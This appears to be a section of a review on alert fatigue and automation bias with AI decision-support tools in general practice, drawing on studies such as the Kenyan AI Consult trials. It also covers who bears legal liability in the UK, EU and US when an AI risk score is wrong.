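GPs' computers already show many alerts. *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care* describes British systems that show pop-ups about cheaper drugs and drug interactions. The GP must close these pop-ups before continuing but can otherwise ignore them. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care*, a systematic review of GPs' experiences, reports a steady increase in such reminders.

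Recent counts of alerts per GP are scarce, and the best figures on volume come from hospitals. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds per alert. That is rarely long enough to check anything in the record. The study also cites research in which clinicians ignored up to 96% of alerts.

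Recorded override rates are lower in primary care but still high. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6%) and postponed it until the next visit another 14.6% of the time.

A second example comes from alerts about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break the drugs down. Doctors in family and internal medicine overrode 52% of these alerts and hospital inpatient teams overrode 14%, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. Across all specialties, clinicians overrode about 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such a drug before and only 4% for the rest. Family doctors may therefore override more alerts because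 more of their patients have already taken the drug without trouble, not because they are more careless. The overall override rate might have risen if clinicians were growing tired of the alert, but it showed no upward trend between 2020 and 2024.

Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* notes that a clinician may override an alert because it is a duplicate, comes at the wrong time or concerns a known exception. A high override rate therefore indicates a problem with the alerts or with the response to them, but doesn't show which.

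### How fatigue arises

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, when a clinician has too much work, or work that is too complex, to separate useful alerts from useless ones. The second is desensitisation, when she sees the same alert so often that she stops noticing it. Overload could affect a GP on her first day with new software, before she has seen any alert often enough to become desensitised to it.

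The 1,070 flags in the example could lead to both. If each flagged patient visited five times a year and a pop-up appeared at every visit, the practice would see 5,350 pop-ups a year, or about 21 each working day. More than nine in ten would be false alarms, and most would be repeats.

*Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a visit. Repeated alerts lowered acceptance further. If a GP acts on half of all alerts that appear alone, and each extra alert cuts this rate by 30%, the GP would act on 35% of alerts when two appear in a visit.

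| Alerts during one visit | Chance that the GP acts on each | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 25% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 17% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.60 |

With these numbers, a fourth alert would reduce the total number of alerts the GP acts on. The real effect may be smaller, because patients who set off many alerts tend to be more complicated, which may itself leave the GP less time for each alert.

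### The red alerts in Kenya

AI Consult uses a language model to warn clinicians in busy Kenyan primary care clinics of possible mistakes. At the start of the study by Korom and colleagues, the tool's first response was red for at least one part of the visit in about 45% of visits. Clinicians had to open and acknowledge every red alert before they could continue.

For the later randomised trial, which found no clear effect on treatment failure, Agweyu and colleagues had a panel of family physicians review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate (49.4% definitely and 42.4% mostly), 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly, and 23.2% not at all.

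The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians ignored 232 alerts, so in at least 484 of the 716 cases where the panel objected, the clinician had followed the advice at least partly. The panel probably often thought that partial action was not enough.

An approval rate of 92% is compatible with a positive predictive value of 7.5% because AI Consult checked for problems far more common than a rare cancer. Reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool. If half of all visits contain a problem, a flag with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a positive predictive value of 89%. The Kenyan result is therefore weak evidence of how often alerts for a rare cancer would be right.

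The panel may also have been generous, because it saw the model's advice. Korom and colleagues' reviewers did not see the tool's advice, and they found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where its last response on treatment was red. The comparison is rough, because some clinicians had good reason to disagree with an alert and left it red, and the reviewers often disagreed with one another.

### Harmful advice in 1,469 records

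An earlier version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. They found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of the responses. For example, the model expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision".

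The reviewers judged that 115 responses (7.8%) contained actively harmful recommendations, 37 of them a major safety concern. Clinicians did not change their notes after 62% of all responses, but harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final record in 67 of the 115 cases (58%). Clinicians took up only 22% of beneficial advice, according to the study. Good advice still had more effect in absolute numbers, removing or reducing a risk in 118 visits.

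The contrast between 58% and 22% probably exaggerates how readily clinicians accept bad advice. When the researchers later checked the cases that reviewers had called major, many were judgement calls. In most, the model had failed to flag a test or treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, but had to change the plan to follow advice that removed a risk. The result may mainly show that clinicians tend to keep their original plans. One reviewer also contributed 10 of the 37 major cases. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm.

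A model's output can still be dangerous when it matches the clinician's decision. A clinician who is unsure about a prescription might otherwise have looked it up, but may stop worrying once the model marks it as acceptable.

### Experiments with wrong advice

A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether training protects doctors from wrong advice. It enrolled 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and critically evaluating its answers. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group got correct recommendations in every case, and the other got deliberate errors in three. About 70% of the doctors chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

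The average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the group given only correct advice and 73.3% in the group given some wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only three of the six cases contained wrong advice, so the difference in those cases was probably about 28 points. Because the trial had no group without AI, it is unclear how much of that difference was harm from the wrong advice and how much was benefit from the correct advice.

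In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients chosen to be difficult to diagnose. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but its suggestions appeared on screen in only some of them, chosen at random. After statistical adjustment, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3% of those without.

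When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 39% where it was hidden. The 56% figure alone would therefore overstate automation bias, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance. The research team included the assistant's maker. This experiment is the closest of these to general practice, and it suggests that visible advice helped overall but may also have caused some errors.

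In another experiment, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, used an AI system that put fictional patients into categories, much as a risk score would. It wrongly labelled some as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as less sensitive. Doctors then treated a series of patients and struggled to learn that both groups responded equally, even though the results they saw showed this. A GP would have even less chance to notice a wrong ten-year risk, because the outcome might not appear for years.

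The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that wrong AI advice often made clinicians' diagnoses worse, but that experts and more confident users were less likely to follow it. Expertise is harder to rely on in general practice because it covers so many diseases. GP trainees interviewed for the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that this breadth and the lack of colleagues to consult made language models more useful, but also made it more tempting to accept their suggestions unchecked.

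Evidence from real care is less alarming. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with those of doctors who did not, and found no systematic difference. This counts against widespread copying, but the result would be the same if the doctors had mostly ignored the assessments, or if the assessments had agreed with what they would have written anyway.

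### Why the two problems occur together

A clinician who ignores most alerts may still trust software too much, because alert fatigue and automation bias can both come from deciding without checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation to limited attention and found that people are especially likely to skip checks when their mental workload is high. Heavy workload is also a proposed cause of alert fatigue.

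A busy GP who does not check an alert has to judge it in some quicker way, such as by whether it looks familiar or agrees with her plan. She may dismiss a correct warning because the last ten were false. She may also accept a wrong suggestion because it supports the prescription she was about to write.

A GP can also rely too much on the absence of an alert. In the practice of 10,000, patients without a flag have a risk of about 0.2%, compared with 1% for the whole practice. That is reassuring on average, but 20 of the unflagged patients have the condition. If one of them mentions a new symptom, the GP may take it less seriously because the software did not flag the patient. A GP who is tired of the 990 false alarms could still trust the software when it gives no alert.

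Ignored alerts and over-reliance are hard to fix together because fewer false alarms should make clinicians pay more attention to the remaining alerts, but may also lead them to check those alerts less. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which the system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility. When later suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The suggestions were only presented as coming from AI, and the experiment did not test whether the ten correct ones caused the later trust.

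Encouraging clinicians to follow alerts has a similar drawback. Suppose coaching led clinicians to follow 90% of the 1,000 Kenyan red alerts instead of 50%, whether or not the alerts were sound. They would act on about 367 more of the safe and appropriate alerts and 17 more of the unsafe or inappropriate ones. That would probably be a good trade unless the bad advice was much more serious. The same coaching would be much harder to justify for a flag that is wrong 12 times out of 13 and leads to a risky procedure.

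General warnings that the software makes mistakes may reduce trust in good and bad advice alike. A better remedy would tell clinicians which answers to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this on 72 doctors with AI training, who worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, language models may be worse at spotting mistakes they would make themselves than the errors planted in this study.

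### Severity tiers and timing

AI Consult uses three colours so that it interrupts clinicians only for serious problems. A red alert opens a pop-up, a yellow one shows a bell that the clinician can ignore, and a green tick means the model has flagged no problems. The developers first used only red alerts, then added yellow for less serious problems. They added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

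Colours alone did not change behaviour much. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, both among clinicians who saw the alerts and in a comparison group for whom the software recorded alerts without displaying them. The managers then coached clinicians and showed each one how their rate compared with their colleagues'. The share fell to 20% among those who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The share of visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%, so clinicians may have learned to avoid the mistakes, or at least to write notes that did not set off an alert.

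A clinician who reads the green tick as approval could miss a treatment error. Independent reviewers found such errors in 34% of visits where the tool's last response on treatment was green. A message listing what the software checked would be safer than a general sign that all is well.

Developers of a risk score could tie each tier to a calibrated probability, such as yellow from 3% and red from 10%. The Kenyan developers instead set their thresholds through the wording and examples in the prompt, and found that early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Thresholds set this way could shift when a supplier changes the model.

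The timing of an alert also affects whether clinicians act on it. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. The Kenyan developers considered checking the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained it to the patient and found it awkward to change. They chose to check each part of the record as the clinician finished writing it.

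This works for a mistake in today's prescription. But a visit about a sore throat offers no natural point to raise a ten-year cardiovascular risk, which is better shown when the GP is reviewing medication or blood pressure.

### Lists instead of pop-ups

A practice can also collect flags in a list for a nurse, pharmacist or GP to review at a set time. In 650 of the 742 overrides in the kidney disease study, clinicians said they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, review the chart or discuss the matter with the patient. Most of these clinicians had not rejected the advice, and at least some seem to have wanted to deal with it later. With a list, they would not have to rely on memory after closing a pop-up.

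Lists suit decisions that can wait a week, such as those about statins or overdue tests, but they are unsafe for urgent symptoms unless someone checks them several times a day. They also don't reduce the number of false alarms. Reviewing the 1,070 flags in the example would take about 89 hours at five minutes each, and a reviewer who has found 30 false alarms in a row may start to clear the rest without reading them. A convenient list doesn't guarantee useful action either. The Welsh practices that worked from printed PRISM lists did not reduce emergency admissions.

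### Showing the source

Displaying the passage behind a score should help a GP catch errors. Under US law, decision support software can avoid regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis of its recommendations. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, the law firm Cooley's account of the 2026 guidance, notes that the Food and Drug Administration still supports its concern about automation bias with a single aeronautics paper from 2004.

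Newer evidence shows that sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology doctors answer questions alone, then showed them a language model's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors rated whether the citations supported the model's answers and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

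| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor switched to the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 92% | 35% |

The simplest explanation is that a citation that seemed to support an answer led doctors to accept it more often, right or wrong. But the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations more favourably. The lower row is also based on only 48 decisions. Still, every doctor had committed to an answer before seeing the model's, so asking GPs to record their own judgement first may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

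Citations were still useful, because the model was right more often when doctors judged that they supported its answer. A passage from the patient's record is easier to check than a textbook, although it can confirm only facts such as whether the patient smoked, not that the stated risk is correct. To help GPs catch mistakes like the one about the former smoker, software should show the whole cited sentence with its date, along with any entry that contradicts it.

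### Limiting the number of alerts

A practice could limit the number of alerts per visit or per week and show only the most important. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre where clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per hospital admission, 92% of which were found to be clinically insignificant on later review. The centre withdrew the system and introduced more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them.

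Ten tools may each seem reasonable but together give the GP too many alerts. Limiting the number of alerts forces developers to compare conditions. If the practice allows only two alerts per visit, someone must decide whether a possible cancer matters more than an untreated cardiovascular risk. Ranking by probability alone would be a mistake, because a less likely condition may be more dangerous or easier to treat.

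Limiting the number of flags means missing some cases. If the practice in the example had time to review only about 140 flags, it could raise the threshold until specificity reached 99%. The GPs would then find 42 cases among 141 flagged patients, and each alert would deserve serious attention. But the software would no longer flag the other 38 patients with the condition it had found at the lower threshold. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on how many of those 38 the GPs would have found among 1,070 flags. A practice can learn this only by measuring what its staff do with the flags.

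## Who is responsible when a score is wrong

Whatever threshold a practice chooses, its software will score some patients with cancer below it. If a GP relies on that score and the diagnosis comes late, the patient may complain or sue. In the UK, the claim would most likely be against the GP or the practice, even if the mistake began with a company that neither can oversee. Lawyers, doctors' organisations and regulators disagree about whether this is fair and whether the law needs to change.

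### A low score and a late diagnosis

Suppose a language model reads the record of the 61-year-old woman whose three symptoms appear only in written notes, and estimates her chance of an undiagnosed ovarian cancer. Three weeks earlier, the company that supplies the practice's record system switched to a new version of the model, which often overlooks symptoms noted at visits about something else. It picks up the bloating but misses the loss of appetite and the early fullness, and puts her risk at about 0.1%. With all three symptoms, it could have been as high as 1.9%. Her GP, who had been thinking of ordering a blood test, sees the low score and decides to wait. Eight months later, a hospital finds that she has advanced cancer.

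The GP knew her patient was bloated. She could have asked about appetite and fullness, read the earlier notes or ordered the test anyway, but could not have known that the model had changed or that its scores had become too low.

The practice chose to switch the tool on. It could have asked for evidence that the tool worked on patients like its own, trained its staff and checked a sample of low-scoring records. It could not have spotted the fault from its own cancer diagnoses, because it would have had too few. If 5 in 10,000 women of this age have an undiagnosed ovarian cancer, a practice with 1,500 women of that age has, on average, fewer than one case at a time.

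The supplier was in the best position to prevent this mistake. It decided which notes went to the model, which version read them and what the GP saw on the screen. Before switching versions, it could have run both on the same records and seen that the new one found fewer symptoms. If it served 500 practices of this size, it would also have had about 375 cases to learn from as doctors diagnosed them.

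The model's developer controlled the training and could test how well the model read medical notes in general. But the developer may not have known about the supplier's prompt, or even that anyone was using the model to look for cancer. Not knowing would be a much weaker excuse if the developer had marketed the model for this purpose.

### How negligence law judges the GP

To win a negligence claim in England, the patient must show that the GP owed her a duty of care, fell below the required standard and so caused her harm. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't* summarises the two cases that set the standard. Under the Bolam case of 1957, a GP meets it if a responsible body of professionals would have acted in the same way. The Bolitho case added that their opinion must be logically defensible.

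Courts have not yet settled how this standard applies to care that involves AI, according to *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. The fullest guide is a legal statement that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce, which a senior judge chairs, clarifies how English law applies to new technology (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). Its statement does not bind any court (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

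If a GP followed a wrong low score, a court would ask whether responsible GPs would have relied on such a score for this patient. The law firm Mills & Reeve thinks a clinician who follows an AI tool that stages a cancer wrongly would probably be liable if she took no reasonable steps to make sure the advice was correct. But if she relied on the tool reasonably, she did not breach her duty and the claim against her fails, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026).

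The case depends on what counts as a reasonable check. A GP who did not ask a 61-year-old woman with bloating about her appetite would have a weak defence, because the GP did not need software to ask. The defence would be stronger if the patient had come about something else and mentioned no symptoms.

The same test applies to a GP who overrides a correct score. Suppose the tool found all three symptoms and advised a blood test, and the GP dismissed the advice. A recent normal scan might be a logical reason to do so. Her decision would be much harder to defend if her only reason was that the last ten alerts had been false. In the earlier example of 1,070 flags, a GP who ignored all of them would be right 12 times out of 13, but she could still be negligent if the test she skipped was cheap and safe.

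The taskforce also thinks a professional could be negligent for not using AI at all. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the taskforce's example of a radiologist who doesn't use a reasonably priced system that is extremely effective at finding tumours. Berz, in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, would limit this duty to tools that an institution has endorsed and that are transparent enough for doctors to judge when to trust them. On that view, a GP could safely disregard an unvalidated direct estimate, but would need a good reason to ignore QRISK3, which NICE recommends and whose formula is public.

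Even a negligent GP is liable only if proper care would probably have led to a better result. If the blood test would have come back normal, the claim may fail. Suppose an earlier diagnosis would have raised the woman's chance of survival from 20% to 40%. She would still probably have died of the cancer, so she generally could not recover damages for the lost chance of a cure, though she might for extra pain or months of life lost. If the claim is that the GP misused a tool, the patient may also have to show what the tool would have produced if the GP had used it properly, which Clyde & Co warn could be hard to reproduce.

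### Whom mock jurors blame

Experiments on blame mostly come from the United States, where juries decide many malpractice cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of the case, one of which did not mention AI.

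Participants judged a radiologist who missed an abnormality more harshly when the AI had found it. According to the podcast Code & Cure, the radiologist gained little protection when the AI had missed it too. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were less harsh on radiologists who had disagreed with the AI if they were told how often it made mistakes.

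If jurors treated GPs in the same way, a GP who accepted a wrong low score would get little credit for agreeing with the software, and one who dismissed a correct warning would be worse off than a GP with no software at all. A risk tool would then increase a GP's legal exposure overall.

A second experiment tested whether the way a doctor works affects blame. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who found no brain bleed on a scan that AI had correctly flagged as abnormal. In one version, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the flag, and in the other he looked both before and after. Nearly 75% of participants thought the radiologist had failed in his duty when he looked once, compared with about 53% when he looked twice.

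The patient got the same wrong diagnosis in both versions, so the experiment measured how careful the radiologist seemed, not how good the care was. A GP who records her own judgement before seeing a score might win similar sympathy, even though that habit may do little to stop her relying too much on the score.

These results have limited force in England, where a judge decides such claims after hearing expert evidence. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that earlier experiments on rejecting AI advice used American lay jurors. They set up a cross-national trial because nobody knew whether court-appointed experts would judge doctors as those jurors did. Experts in general practice would already know how many flags are false alarms, while jurors seem to need to be told.

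### Blame for errors the GP cannot detect

Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) argues that clinicians risk becoming a "liability sink", absorbing the blame for faults elsewhere in the system. Medical Protection defends doctors against claims, so it has an interest in the answer. By the paper's account, the clinician has to approve the decision but has little control over the tool and may barely understand how it produces its results. The patient can sue her for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice, while the developer is much harder to sue. The paper concludes that the law places liability on someone who could not have prevented the error, and gives the developer too little reason to make the tool safer.

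One of Medical Protection's hypothetical cases concerns a 64-year-old man with a cough. AI finds nothing on his chest X-ray, a radiologist, reassured by this, reports no significant abnormality, and the GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later he has lung cancer that has spread, and a review finds an abnormality on the first X-ray. Medical Protection concludes that the radiologist and the developer should both be liable. Because the radiologist could have seen the abnormality, the case supports shared liability better than it supports the claim that clinicians carry the blame for errors they cannot detect.

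If a language model directly estimated the ten-year cardiovascular risk of a man without symptoms at 5% when his true risk was 10%, nothing in the consultation would reveal the mistake. The GP would also have no extracted facts to check against the record.

Fear of blame can also affect care before anyone makes a claim. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice* (Madeira, Águas and colleagues, 2026) cites an Italian survey in which most of 254 psychiatrists reported practising defensively. The survey was not about AI, but a GP with the same worry might refer every flagged patient, which would remove the human judgement that was supposed to make the tool safe. One psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* expected doctors to take the blame, saying that "ultimately, it's still going to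 be the doctor".

The usual reply is that doctors have always used imperfect tests. *AI in the NHS*, by the law firm JMW, calls Medical Protection's fears misplaced because negligence law has adapted to every new surgical and diagnostic technique. GPs already rely on blood results they cannot verify. If a laboratory reports a wrong potassium level, nobody expects the GP to have repeated the analysis. A court would accept that she had acted reasonably unless she failed to notice that the result did not fit the patient.

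This reply is convincing for a score with known error rates that someone checks regularly, as laboratories do with their analysers. It is weaker for a direct estimate from a general-purpose model, whose error rate in the GP's own practice may never have been measured. The GP cannot make up for that by judging carefully, because she has nothing to judge the number against. Her safest course is to ignore it, and then the practice has little reason to display it.

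The financial risk to GPs is also smaller than the phrase "liability sink" suggests. State schemes have covered GPs and their staff in England and Wales for NHS work since April 2019, without charging them individually, according to the BMA's *State-backed GP indemnity scheme* (2024). In England the cover for clinical negligence is unlimited (NHS Resolution's *Existing Liability Scheme for General Practice frequently asked questions*). This cover applies even when staff use AI in ways their organisation has not approved, but it does not pay to defend a criminal charge of gross negligence. The NHS therefore pays the damages, but the GP still faces the complaint and perhaps an investigation. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, holds them responsible for decisions that AI has influenced, according to an article in Pulse. Doctors in private practice must arrange their own cover.

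Both sides give less attention to the patient. If a court accepts that the GP relied on the score reasonably, the woman's claim against the GP fails, and she gets no compensation unless the practice, the supplier or the developer is liable.

### Claims against the practice, the supplier and the developer

A practice is liable for the negligence of its employees. Some organisations also have a non-delegable duty, which means they stay responsible for a patient's care even when another company does part of the work. The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust that buys a diagnostic tool and cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect (Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026)). A GP practice may well owe a similar duty, but the example concerns a trust. In guidance on AI that writes consultation notes, NHS England warned that practices "may still be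 liable" for negligence claims, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*.

The health service could then try to recover the money from the supplier under an indemnity, if the contract includes one. Otherwise, it can ask a court to make the supplier contribute, but only if the supplier was also liable to the patient. NHS Resolution advises organisations to require manufacturers to hold enough cover and to agree in advance how money would be recovered. A single practice has little power to insist on such terms. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concluded that AI developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

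The success of a negligence claim against the model's developer depends largely on what harm the developer could have foreseen. The taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). But if a developer sells its model to health services for reading patients' notes, it is hard to argue that a missed cancer was unforeseeable.

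The patient could also bring a product liability claim under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. She would have to prove that a product was defective and harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. However, the Act was written for physical goods. Clyde & Co think it might cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but not a chatbot, and a risk score inside a record system looks more like the chatbot.

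The Law Commission, which advises Parliament on reforming the law in England and Wales, wants to close this gap. In *Product liability*, it proposes to count software and AI systems as products however the user receives them. Under its proposals, courts could presume a defect where proof is exceptionally difficult. The final deadline for claims, now ten years after the product was supplied, would become 25 years for harm that takes a long time to appear. For example, a man wrongly told in 2027 that his ten-year cardiovascular risk is low might have a heart attack in 2038, after the present deadline. The consultation ends on 14 January 2027 and the Commission expects to publish its final report late that year, so a new law is some way off.

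Even under the proposed law, one missed cancer would not prove a defect. A tool that finds 80 cancers in every 100 will miss 20 even when it works as its maker described. The woman would have a much better case if she could show that the new version of the model missed symptoms that the old version had detected.

### The European Union and the United States

The EU has already made this change. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI that is not part of a device, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (Mondaq's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*). Courts can order a company to disclose evidence once a claimant has presented a plausible case. If the company does not comply, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect. Madeira and colleagues stress that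 these rules ease the claimant's burden of proof but do not remove it. Medical Protection expects the directive to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026 too, so a patient in Belfast could have a claim against a software company that a patient in Birmingham would not have.

Whether a doctor or clinic was negligent still depends on each country's own law, not on the directive. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier, but listed it for withdrawal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

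The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm and does not provide compensation. It classes most AI in regulated medical devices as high-risk, which brings duties to manage risks, keep logs and allow for human oversight. As adopted in 2024, the Act set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026 and allowed longer for some AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties to December 2027 at the latest for most systems and August 2028 for products such as medical devices, so the original dates may no longer hold.

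In the United States, doctors who use AI are subject to ordinary malpractice law. The "learned intermediary" doctrine generally lets a drug manufacturer meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who then advises the patient. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, argue that this doctrine works differently when AI assists a clinician and when it advises a patient directly. They also think malpractice law may eventually require doctors to ask whether patients have taken prescribing advice from a chatbot.

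American device rules add to the pressure on doctors. They include an exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. A company that relies on this exemption has in effect said that doctors can catch the software's errors, and it could use the same point in its defence if a doctor missed one.

### What the National Commission recommends

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare advises the MHRA, the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members agreed early on that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to the use of AI. The MHRA (2026) has summarised the 761 responses to the Commission's call for evidence.

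In each main group of respondents, between 77% and 88% thought the law on liability was insufficient or had gaps. Three quarters of patients and members of the public called it insufficient, as did half of health professionals. In industry, 62% thought existing law worked in most cases but left some uncertainty, and 14% thought it was sufficient. People chose whether to respond, so these figures do not represent the whole population.

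Most respondents did not want accountability to rest with one person or institution, but they disagreed about who should be liable when a patient is harmed. Some named the professional, some the healthcare provider and some the manufacturer.

The Commission published its own report on 10 September 2026. It recommends a "shared-responsibility model", with separate duties for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. It says contracts should set out what each party will do to control risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" (quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*). The Commission also asks the health department to bring healthcare organisations together to make sure patients can get redress when their care falls short.

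In the woman's case, such a contract could require the supplier to compare each new version with the old one and warn practices before switching. The GP would still have to ask a bloated patient the right questions, so each would be responsible for what they could control. HSSIB, which investigates safety problems in English healthcare, also supports shared responsibility in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

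A contract between a practice and a supplier does not normally help a patient who wants to sue the supplier. Medical Protection welcomed the Commission's recognition of the "liability sink" problem but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendation on product liability law. The government has promised to respond formally to the report.

### Records that show what went wrong

If nobody kept the right records, the woman's GP, the practice and the supplier could argue for years about whose mistake it was. An investigator who had those records could answer most of the questions quickly.

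| Record | What it would show in this case |
|---|---|
| Version of the model, the prompt and the threshold, with dates | The supplier changed the model three weeks before the visit |
| The notes sent to the model | The entries on appetite and fullness reached it |
| The full output, with the symptoms it found and their sources | It listed only the bloating |
| What the GP saw, and when | A risk of 0.1% appeared before she decided to wait |
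| The GP's own findings and reasons | She had considered a blood test and gave the score as a reason for waiting |

If the second record had shown that the entries never reached the model, the fault would have been in the supplier's software rather than the model. If the output had listed all three symptoms beside a risk of 0.1%, the model would have read the notes correctly but estimated the risk badly.

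The system has to save the original output, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Companies also have a legal reason to keep these records. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information it controls. Records for a ten-year risk score would have to last well over ten years to be useful.

NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which tools and versions were in use and to document reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. Clyde & Co suggest that clinicians who consult a chatbot also note the prompt and why they agreed with the answer. Software can save versions, inputs and outputs automatically, but only the GP can give her reasons. If she spent one minute doing so for each of the 1,070 flags in the earlier example, it would take about 18 hours.

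It would be better for practices to ask GPs for a reason whenever the score changes the plan, in either direction, than only when they override the software. Asking only about overrides would have left no explanation in the woman's case, because her GP agreed with the score. A few words, such as "blood test deferred, low cancer score", would be enough.

### What patients should be told

*Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that patients told the Commission they want to know when AI is used in their care, and that the Commission's report sets out a "proportionate approach" to informing them. Under English law, patients have had a right to hear about alternative treatments since the Montgomery case of 2015, but the McCulloch case of 2023 limited this to options the doctor considers reasonable (Kennedys' *Are we moving towards a duty on clinicians to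 adopt artificial intelligence*). Neither case was about software, so they do not settle whether a GP must mention a risk score.

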